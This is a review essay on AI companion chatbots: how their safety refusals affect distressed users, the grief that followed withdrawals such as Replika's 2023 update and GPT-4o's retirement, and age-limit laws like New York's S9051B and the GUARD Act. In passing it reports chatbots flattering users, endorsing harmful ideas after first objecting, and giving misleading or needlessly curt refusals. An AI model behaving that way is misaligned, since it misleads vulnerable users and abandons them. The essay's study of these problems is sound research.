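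One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbot characters and had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it refused to discuss something, he was angry that a friend would set limits on their conversation. Another man saw the chatbot only as a tool, but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him in an online dispute. Users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early. One clinician tells all her patients at the start that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves.

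Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a refusal together with the relationship that came before it. A product that states its limits and keeps some distance does better than one that cultivates intimacy and then withdraws, even if both refuse in the same words. The trial by Kirk and colleagues makes this plausible, because people who used warmer chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended. A company could therefore make its refusals less painful by changing how the chatbot behaves in ordinary conversations.

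In the second stage, something sets off the safeguard, sometimes by mistake. An older man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot told him it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt the chatbot was on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. When a woman was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, the chatbot replied that it could not break curses for her.

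Both groups wanted chatbots to ask what a user meant before refusing. Clinicians do this when they assess suicide risk, asking whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means. For requests that might be illicit, OpenAI instead says the model should usually assume good intentions and help if the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer. It should not question the user to decide whether to refuse, so people with innocent requests, such as calculating the volume of a sphere, don't have to explain themselves. But for someone who might be suicidal, a question can itself be a form of support, because it gives the person a chance to explain.

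The third stage is the message itself. In a hard refusal, the chatbot says plainly that it can't help, while in a soft refusal it steers the user toward something else. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights wants a flight to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". The recommended reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, without mentioning that the model is not looking for flights.

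One woman told Tang and colleagues that her first hard refusals made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them because she could tell when she had triggered a safeguard. She thought soft refusals were gentler for newcomers but over time made it harder to trust anything the chatbot said. In September 2025 OpenAI adopted a style it calls "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can. The company expects this to be more transparent, but that depends on whether the model tells the user what it is leaving out.

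The same woman liked Replika's wording, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it blamed the system instead of her. One therapist warned that people who are already ashamed or hopeless might conclude after a refusal that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". But if Replika has deliberately blocked the topic, its apology is misleading. A chatbot could instead say that its maker does not let it discuss the subject, which would be honest and still not blame the user.

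The fourth stage of most refusals is a referral to someone else. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. The older man, however, felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew he could. A disabled woman was distressed by suggestions to take a walk outside. She also avoided the US crisis line, 988, because she feared for her privacy and thought a call might bring police to her door.

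The professionals mostly supported referrals anyway, because they considered a chatbot's own advice too unpredictable in a crisis. One admitted that a bare phone number could make it seem that "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking which of two services the person is more likely to use, since choosing might help them act. Tang and colleagues warn that legal requirements to refer suicidal users may encourage companies to use standard messages that are easy to defend but ignore the person's situation.

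The fifth stage is what the user does next, which largely determines whether the refusal helped. Some people calmed down and accepted the refusal. One man accepted that the chatbot was "trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help him. The woman who had asked about prayer switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, an example of substitution.

One professional described clients who felt betrayed after an intervention to prevent suicide and vowed to reveal nothing more. A human therapist has a chance to rebuild that trust over the following weeks. Another professional proposed that a chatbot check whether users had called the services it recommended, since users who felt attached to it would not want to disappoint it. This might work, but it would use people's attachment to influence them, which is uncomfortably close to what critics accuse companies of doing to keep people online.

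### What the ratings show

Tang and colleagues also asked the survey participants to rate refusals in written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Across both groups, participants expected refusals to be slightly harmful in the short term (3.49 on average) and almost neutral in the long term (4.07).

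The difference of 0.43 between professionals' and users' ratings could easily be due to chance, because both groups were small and individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92. It could also reflect the scenarios they judged, since users rated ones that matched their own reasons for using chatbots, while professionals were assigned scenarios at random.

Only 13 of the 32 users had ever been refused when seeking support, so most were imagining how it would feel. The long-term scores are predictions too, since nobody followed users for weeks after a refusal. The researchers based the scenarios on 18 news articles and social media posts, most of which were negative. People rarely post about a refusal that helped them, so the scores may make refusals look worse than they are.

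The study is least informative about romantic companions because Tang and colleagues excluded romantic and sexual role-play, although one scenario drew on reports of chatbots rejecting a user's romantic interest. The interviews show that refusals can hurt people and sometimes help them, but not how often either happens.

### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) define "abrupt refusal secondary harm" as psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation for safety reasons, without any transition or closure. The harm is secondary because the safeguard adds it to whatever was already troubling the user.

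In Ni and Yang's account, a user confides in the chatbot and comes to feel safe with it. A safeguard then replaces the chatbot's attentive replies with a script. The user interprets the change as rejection, feels ashamed or abandoned, and becomes less willing to seek help again, including from people. They base this on attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and caregivers and now also covers adult relationships. They add that therapists consider it unethical to drop a client without preparation. A therapist may restrict a client in a crisis, but stays involved.

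This explanation fits several of the interviews by Tang and colleagues, including one with a man who felt he was "losing a friend". But there is little direct evidence for it. Ni and Yang rely on individual reports, such as a social media post by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted. They present the concept as a starting point for research and have no data on how common or severe the harm is. Someone who feels worse after a refusal may already have been getting worse.

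Ni and Yang write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use refusals that "terminate dialogue" and redirect users to crisis resources. This claim conflicts with OpenAI's published rule against quitting. Its models may sometimes break the rule, or the disagreement may be partly about what counts as ending a conversation. A chatbot that answers every message with the same hotline number has not ended the conversation, but the user may feel that it has.

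They propose an alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, which has ten steps. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When it detects danger, it slows the conversation down instead of stopping it, acknowledges the user's feelings and explains which limit applies. It then offers at least two safe options, takes responsibility for the limit, helps the user carry out their choice and checks that the plan suits them. Finally, it summarizes what they have done and invites the user to return.

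Suppose a user who has been confiding in a companion chatbot for an hour writes that they can't see a way through the night. The chatbot might begin, "It makes sense that you'd feel overwhelmed after all you've been through," then say that "some of my safety rules might limit this topic" and ask how that feels to hear. If the user replied that it felt like being dropped again, the chatbot would answer, "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." It would offer to practice a calming exercise, plan a call to a helpline or draft a message to someone the user trusts. If the user chose the message, they would write it together.

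This is an untested hypothesis, though it sounds kinder than a script. Ni and Yang call for randomized trials and acknowledge that the extra steps could prolong a dangerous conversation. Clark's study gives a reason to take that risk seriously, because several chatbots raised concerns at first and then endorsed the harmful idea when pressed. Each extra exchange gives the user another chance to argue the chatbot out of its refusal. A person in immediate danger may also need an ambulance more than a conversation about how the rules make them feel.

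Some of the suggested wording also blurs the boundary that a refusal is supposed to set. One sample line refers to "what's safe for both of us", as if the chatbot were in danger too. The closing invitation to come back could comfort someone who feels abandoned, but it directs them back to the app instead of to another person.

### Whether a staged refusal is harm reduction

Under the Compassionate Completion Standard, a chatbot gently withholds information about suicide methods, and the user cannot get it by choosing a different option. The user can keep talking to the companion, and the chatbot tries to make the rest of the conversation safer. The standard therefore combines refusal of the topic with harm reduction for companion use. One of the professionals in the study by Tang and colleagues similarly compared offering a choice of crisis services to harm reduction.

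The combination works less well when the chatbot declines a role. Someone who wants a calming conversation can still have one after the chatbot refuses to discuss methods of suicide, but someone who wants a romantic partner loses what they came for, even if the chatbot stays friendly and will talk about other things. Gentle wording may make that loss less painful without making the policy less restrictive. Ending the chat is the closest of the three kinds of refusal to pure restriction, unless the chatbot has first put the user in touch with another person.

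Whether a staged refusal counts as restriction or harm reduction also affects how to test it. Tang and colleagues point out that standard tests of refusal usually examine a single exchange and record whether the model declined. That is enough to show whether it withheld a dangerous answer, but a claim to reduce harm requires evidence about what happened to the user afterwards. Researchers could randomly assign distressed users to a brief refusal or a staged one, with both versions meant to withhold the same information and human staff ready to step in. They could then compare how distressed people were the next day, how many had contacted another person, and how often the chatbot had disclosed the information it was meant to withhold.

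## Withdrawing a companion people already use

Withdrawing a companion, unlike never offering one, ends a relationship that users already value, so a policy meant to protect them can also hurt them. Researchers have repeatedly found distress in users' online communities after a withdrawal, but they have not followed the same people long enough to learn whether losing the companion left them better or worse off.

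### Losing a particular companion

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. Their imagined mourning for Replika averaged 64 on a 100-point scale, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. The respondents came from Replika's official online communities, so they were probably more attached to it than the typical user.

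A company can cause this kind of loss without closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier psychological research suggests that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory. A companion that remembers every conversation but suddenly turns cold may therefore seem like a different individual.

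To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. People who read that their companion had become cold and rejected them scored 51 for mourning, while people who read that nothing had changed scored 8. In a similar experiment, even a technical improvement caused mourning if it weakened the relationship. Users who imagined that their companion could be in love with more than 600 other people at once scored 40, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. Imagined reactions may differ from real ones, but these results help explain why users sometimes mourn after what a company considers an upgrade.

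### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks, but also removed erotic role-play without warning for users everywhere, including adults who had paid for it. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

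De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, but had barely moved over the same weeks of 2022. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total, while posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

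The timing makes the update the likely cause of the change in mood. But the number of posts per day quadrupled, so many of the later posts may have come from people who hadn't posted before. The study therefore can't show how much the average user's mental health changed.

On March 24 Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version, but kept it closed to newer users. This approach, often called grandfathering, prevents new attachments without breaking old ones, but it does not help current users whom the companion is already harming.

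The companion app Soulmate closed completely later that year, for business reasons. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that its users had about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most found the loss emotionally complex and described it as a literal or metaphorical death. They often prepared for the loss with their companion, and most coped by saving its persona and recreating it on another platform.

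Syracuse University's iSchool, where Banks teaches, reports that a few users were disappointed while others were deeply distraught. People who hardly cared about the app had little reason to answer, so the study does not show how common deep grief was.

### Character.AI, GPT-4o and the Chinese apps

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company limited these users to two hours a day for four weeks before the change took effect on November 25. Minors could still make images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. One teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days" (Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*).

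No published study appears to have measured where these teenagers went. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that signing up with a false age was easy and that, anecdotally, young people still got in. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzes 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers, and describes other possible routes. One user had copied old conversations into a second account, and another had built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool because they found waiting for access to return intolerable.

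These accounts show only what some determined users do when they lose access for any reason. We lack numbers on what most of the teenagers did after the ban, and if most moved to less safe apps, the ban may have increased total harm.

OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in stages. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, then restored the older model as an option within days of a public protest. Early in 2026 it announced that access for outside developers would end that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

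In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the August protest, written by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Restoring the old model addressed both that complaint and the grief, so the protest is a poor measure of how many people had lost a companion.

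Some users tried to recreate their GPT-4o companions on GPT-5, with mixed success. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) quotes one who was grieving because the companion was "nothing like themselves" on the new model.

National rules that took effect in China on July 15, 2026, banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. Two large chatbot services dropped their companion features that day. Alibaba's Qwen closed them at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. One user who tried the move gave up because Maoxiang showed advertisements and the characters slipped out of role. Comparing users of the two services could show whether a transition period helps, but nobody appears to have done this.

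### Distress across 19 changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company closed, changed or restricted a companion. Users had no adequate notice in 20 of them, and in 22 the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. Half of the changes were at least partly responses to safety concerns or outside rules, so companies commonly handle these changes poorly even when they aim to protect people.

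For 19 of these cases, the researchers used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They adjusted for trends in unrelated forums. After a typical change, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%, although the margin of error just included no effect. If 100 of every 10,000 posts had contained such language before, about 111 would have afterwards. The odds of anxious language rose by 10.1%.

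Suicidal language increased much more when a change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship than when it only made the app less convenient or worse. This fits the idea of identity discontinuity. But Do and colleagues usually included a change only if users had visibly objected to it, which makes the typical change look more harmful than it is. They also measured the language of whole forums, so an increase in suicidal posts does not necessarily mean that more people were suicidal.

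### From grief to policy

This grief shows that users were attached to their companions, but it doesn't show that the companions were good for them, since people can be attached to things that harm them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married parent who uninstalled a role-play app because it was taking up more and more time and thought. The user had made this decision alone, for the family's sake, and still felt "empty" and "broken". That pain is real, but it isn't evidence that the user should have kept the app.

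Some relationships with Replika were already harmful before 2023. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study in which Laestadius and colleagues examined 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 and found emotional dependence resembling that in dysfunctional human relationships. Users felt that Replika had needs of its own and that they had to look after it.

Restrictions can also help people leave. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 posts, written before the ban, by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Teenagers commonly cut down or quit because they recognized the harm, became more involved in offline life, or were frustrated by new restrictions on the platform. These teenagers already described their use as a problem, so a restriction might do less for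 someone who saw no reason to stop.

Distress after a withdrawal does not prove that the user was addicted, because losing a good source of support also hurts. One of the young people quoted by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi had used an app to manage their mental health, then lost access because they were a minor. Li, a 24-year-old student interviewed by Sixth Tone, said her companion had pulled her out of "the spiral of self-doubt". She had also chatted with it for more than five hours a day, which shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell support from dependence.

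To judge a withdrawal, researchers need to know how people are doing months later, compared with similar people who kept their companion. Character.AI's age limit allows an unusually good comparison, between users who were 17 when it took effect and users who had just turned 18. The two groups differ little in age, so a lasting gap in loneliness or time with friends would probably be due to the limit. Researchers would have to account for users who gave a false age or moved to other apps.

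Even if such a study favored withdrawal, users' grief would still count as a harm. A month of sadness may be justified if it ends years of dependence. But a single bad week could be fatal for someone close to suicide, so a long-term benefit to most users would not excuse withdrawing the companion carelessly.

### Notice, tapering, export and human support

The most direct evidence on giving users notice comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues summarize. Warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those who were more attached. Across the real withdrawals, Do and colleagues found no clear difference in immediate distress between changes with and without adequate notice. But they counted Soulmate's single week as adequate, so their result is little evidence of how two or three months' notice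 would affect users.

**Tapering.** Nobody appears to have compared gradually reducing access to a companion with cutting it off at once. Character.AI's two-hour limit came closest, but it applied to all minors, which left no comparison group. Some of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* gradually used their AI partners less after exams ended or as they recovered from a breakup. Their need faded first, and their use followed. An imposed taper reduces use without reducing the need, so it might only prolong the loss unless the person finds other support in the meantime.

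**Exports and other practical help** have the best evidence from real withdrawals, though that evidence is weak. Do and colleagues found that the odds of lonely language rose about 49% more after changes without practical help than after changes with it. On their estimates, the gap would close in about ten days. They grouped exports with refunds, farewell conversations, mental health resources and continued access to older versions, so they can't tell which of these helped.

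Whether a company should let users export their companion depends on why it is closing the companion. If the company has run out of money, letting users take their companion elsewhere is considerate. If it wants to end harmful dependence, a portable copy may let the dependence continue. One user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept loading saved conversations into a chatbot and watching the companion "glitch, and die again". As a compromise, Character.AI let minors read their old chats without continuing them, which preserves the memories but makes the companion harder to revive.

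In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the option to restore the original companion lowered mourning from 51 to 39. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who believed a change was reversible often got stuck trying to fix it, while those who saw it as final were more likely to move on. These findings are compatible, since a real option to restore the companion can help, while false hope keeps people trying. A company should say plainly whether its decision is final and keep to it. OpenAI's quick reversal in August 2025 may have made the later retirement harder to accept by suggesting that protest would work again.

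There is almost no evidence on human support for people losing a companion, because companies have rarely tried offering it. When Soulmate closed, its users mostly comforted one another in online forums. Banks warns that people may go through deep grief alone if others don't recognize the loss as real. A company planning a closure can see who uses the companion most, so it could offer those people contact with a trained counselor before the app shuts down.

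## Age limits and age checks

An age limit on AI companions can keep minors out of a product or give them a version without the features that encourage attachment. Both approaches need an age check, and every check misclassifies some minors as adults and some adults as minors. How much these errors matter depends on what the misclassified users lose. New York's new law covers far more products than the main ban before Congress, but it usually takes less away from each user.

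### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on October 28, 2026. The law applies to "covered AI companions", which include any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. The law protects people who are physically in New York when they use the product.

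The exemptions cover customer service bots, tools that provide research, technical help or efficiency improvements, and systems that businesses use internally. The first two apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. This makes it hard to claim the research exemption for a general assistant, because an assistant that explains chemistry homework can usually discuss a breakup too.

The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Gioino (2026) points out in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* that companies must keep these features off for known minors and for anyone whose age they haven't confirmed. A company must use an approved method to confirm that a user is not a minor.

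Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported that companies must verify users' ages. The law's text appears to let them switch off the restricted features for everyone instead. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version, objected that the bill required adults to pass an age check before using standard AI functions. That is a fair description if opinions, compliments and memory are standard functions, although an adult who refuses the check could still use the chatbot without them.

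A "covered minor" is someone the company actually knows to be under 18. A 16-year-old who gets past an approved age check is therefore not covered until the company learns their real age, which protects companies from penalties for honest mistakes. The law doesn't specify whether a company "knows" a user's age when the user tells the chatbot that they are in eighth grade. If such remarks count as knowledge, companies will need to act on them, but otherwise companies have a reason not to look for them.

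Only the attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to pay damages, give up profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per user, conversation or message, so it is hard to estimate what a company could owe.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, which gives companies only about two months to prepare. That date appears in the signed text, in the Associated Press story in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Other reports say the law starts 180 days after signing, which would be late April. That date probably comes from an earlier version, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026),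 which legislators later amended.

### The twelve barred features

The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the law.

| Barred feature | What it could stop |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character | A companion saying it felt sad while the user was away |
| Claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | A chatbot calling itself a girlfriend or therapist |
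| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Pleading with the user to stay |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Telling someone who asked about algebra that they seem lonely |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Asking in June about a worry from March |
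| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Claiming to be conscious |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, which the attorney general may name | Depends on future regulations |
| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Helping a child plan a starvation diet |
| Encouraging secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoiding help from adults and professionals | Telling a child to hide the chats from a parent |
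| Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety rules | Continuing a popular role-play that a safeguard should have stopped |
| Sexually explicit content | Erotic role-play |

The bans on encouraging suicide, secrecy and sexual role-play are easy to justify because they protect children from serious harm and take away little of value. The rules on emotion, opinion and memory are more ambitious, since they are meant to stop a chatbot from becoming a companion at all, even if no single message is dangerous.

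There is some evidence that minors would lose little from this. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder chatbots produced less attachment than warmer ones and left people's emotional health no worse. But those participants were adults, and most had not been relying on a companion beforehand, so a lonely 15-year-old might react differently.

The rule on memory could do the most to prevent attachment, but it could also make a chatbot less safe. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die and asks on Tuesday where to buy a rope, the law appears to forbid the chatbot from using what she said on Monday. The law has no exception for emergencies. A chatbot might also have to forget a child's nut allergy from one recipe to the next.

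The rule on unprompted emotional questions creates a similar problem. The clinicians in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to ask what a user meant before refusing. If a boy mentions that he has given away his games and asks how to close an account, asking how he feels could save his life, but it could also count as an unprompted emotional question. An attorney general seems very unlikely to sue over it, but a cautious company might display a hotline number and ask nothing.

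Some ordinary educational uses could also be illegal. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class presents itself as a human character, and one that acts as a tutor may imply a professional relationship. According to ITIF, a technology policy think tank, an earlier version of the bill barred outputs that "prioritize" flattery. The signed text bars outputs that "engage in" it, which could include overly generous praise. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations, and clear ones could solve much of this problem.

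California chose a different method in September 2026. Its law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit. It also bars emotionally manipulative behavior, according to LaCasse. Compliance with New York's list is easier to test, because an investigator can pose as a 14-year-old and see whether the chatbot claims to love them. California's audits could find dangers that legislators didn't think to list, but only if the auditors are competent and independent. By July, 12 states had some kind of chatbot safety law, some of which require only reminders and crisis protocols.

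### The GUARD Act and other proposals

The main proposal for a national ban is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require providers to verify users' ages. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are neither humans nor professionals (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

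The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 on April 30, 2026, to approve U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) after narrowing it. Roll Call reports that an amendment limited age verification to companion chatbots, where the earlier version had included general models. The earlier version would also have made it a crime for companies to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, while the amended one would punish only companies that knowingly provide a chatbot that has them. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 11, and it has not become law.

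If a 15-year-old confides in both a companion app and ChatGPT, the GUARD Act would bar them from the app, but might still allow ChatGPT, depending on whether it counts as a companion. New York's law would let the teenager use both, but neither could act as a friend. Substitution is therefore more likely under the GUARD Act, because teenagers could move their attachment to a general assistant. That could still be an improvement if the assistant had better safeguards.

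Congress is also considering two broader packages on children's online safety. The House passed its KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), the bill would make chatbots disclose that they are AI and require age verification for online pornography. Supporters say it would let states keep stronger rules, but 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce those rules. The outcome of this dispute could affect how much of New York's law survives.

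The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a rival package on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It would require AI companies to create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). It would also legally require technology companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, a requirement the House left out. Some senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

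Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in September 2025 that require companion chatbots to keep sexual, violent and self-harm content from minors, with age checks where necessary. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The codes largely don't cover a chatbot that acts as a child's devoted friend without producing such content, so they do less to prevent dependence than either American measure.

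| Measure | What changes for minors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's S9051B | Most chatbots lose twelve features | Signed; starts January 1, 2027 |
| GUARD Act | AI companions close to them | Approved by a Senate committee; not law |
| House KIDS Act | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Passed by the House; not law |
| Senate Commerce package | Parents manage chatbot use through family accounts | Approved by a Senate committee; not law |
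| Australia's codes | Chatbots must block sexual, violent and self-harm content | Registered; due to apply from March 2026 |

### Bans as product recalls

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, argues that the GUARD Act and New York's law, usually described as bans, work more like product recalls. A recall takes an unsafe product off the market until the maker fixes it. These measures would likewise remove chatbots that simulate human relationships from the market for minors, but not bots that answer questions about a phone plan. Bernstein doesn't count laws that allow companions with a parent's consent as recalls, because the unsafe product would still reach some children.

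A drug company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but a software company usually has to show nothing unless it intends the software for medical use. Bernstein proposes that regulators consider a product's effect on health instead of its maker's intention. Before launching a companion, companies would then have to show that it has adequate safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Companions already on the market would face recall.

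Bernstein also explains why companies are unlikely to fix the problem themselves. A company that makes its companion less engaging loses users to more engaging competitors, so even a well-meaning company has reason to wait. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. Recalling software is easy. Carmakers already fix some defects by sending an update to the car, and a companion company could switch off a harmful feature the same way.

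The main disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. With so little experimental evidence on minors, whichever side has to prove its case will probably lose for now. While researchers investigate, children will keep using companions if the government must prove harm, or go without them if companies must prove safety. Companies have the usage data and could pay for trials, which is a good reason to put the burden on them. Bernstein adds that delay makes later changes more painful because users become attached. The grief that followed Replika's 2023 update supports this.

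New York's law and the GUARD Act do not really give companies a chance to prove that their products help minors. Bernstein uses drug approval to show that a refusal need not be final. Over a third of applications to the US Food and Drug Administration first receive a letter listing problems, and most companies that reapply eventually win approval. New York's law has no equivalent procedure. A company with excellent evidence that a warm study companion with a reliable memory helps lonely teenagers still couldn't offer it to them. It could return to the market only by removing the features that made the product a companion. Bernstein acknowledges that no agency can currently order recalls of AI companions, and a full version of the proposal would need one that could.

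An approval system would also have to consider benefits. Regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when the drugs help patients enough, but Bernstein's three tests cover only harms. Showing that a companion does not displace human relationships could take years, because displacement is hard to measure even in adults. Bernstein would allow limited safety testing before a product returns, since the burden of proof would otherwise amount to a permanent ban.

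The brief also overstates the evidence when it says that companions actively accelerate loneliness. It cites a steep fall since 2003 in the time that people aged 15 to 24 spend in person with friends, but companion chatbots were rare for most of that period. The burden-of-proof argument doesn't depend on this claim, because it requires only a credible risk of serious harm, which the lawsuits and case reports show.

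### What bans take away

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* argues against bans. It says that companions can support young people when no friend or relative is available, and that 122 million Americans live in areas without enough mental health professionals. It also rejects the comparison with tobacco, because every cigarette contains much the same dangerous chemicals, while chatbots differ greatly and their makers can improve them.

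This objection is stronger against some laws than others. The GUARD Act would ban companions for minors, including any that help them. New York's law leaves minors with a chatbot that can answer questions about anxiety at midnight, but not one that remembers the panic attack they described last week. The shortage of professionals is also weak evidence for companions in particular, because the trials of therapeutic chatbots show that a product can help with symptoms without acting as a friend.

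ITIF also warns that broad definitions cover general assistants. It says the original CHAT Act, another Senate bill, was nominally about companions but would also have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and even Siri. The objection applies strongly to New York's law, whose definition includes nearly every general chatbot, and less to the amended GUARD Act. But excluding general assistants would leave out much of the companion use that worries legislators. New York avoids this gap by restricting behavior in any product, but this also restricts some harmless behavior.

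ITIF's defense of flattery is less convincing. It cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad, and concludes that legislators should not try to remove the sycophancy. But people can prefer something that harms them. Bernstein cites a 2026 paper by Cheng and colleagues in the same journal, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. ITIF has a better point about enforcement, which would be difficult because people disagree about what is polite and what is sycophantic.

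The two sides also disagree about free speech. ITIF argues that bans keep speech from minors and from adults who can't or won't prove their age. Bernstein replies that these laws regulate how a product works, and that courts have so far declined to treat companion output as protected speech. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography sites, but most companion conversations aren't sexual. New York's ban on opinions may be harder to defend in court than its limit on memory, because the ban depends on what the chatbot says, while the limit looks like a rule about design.

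ITIF would have device makers offer a "child flag" as an alternative to checking every user's age. A parent would set it once on the child's phone, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults would give up no information, but the flag would protect only children whose parents set it. The father of Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in Lebanon, said the family had never worried about ChatGPT, so they might not have set a flag. ITIF would also give parents more controls, such as time limits, but it opposes making companies collect logs of children's chats for parents to read, because some children use chatbots to discuss subjects they can't safely raise at home.

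### How age checks work

The simplest check is self-declaration, in which users type a birth date or tick a box. It collects very little information, but anyone can lie. New York accepts a self-declaration only from people who say they are minors, which makes sense because few adults would lie to get a more restricted chatbot. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, likewise did not accept a typed birth date as sufficient proof of age. It also barred companies from treating someone as an adult merely because they share a device or internet address with one.

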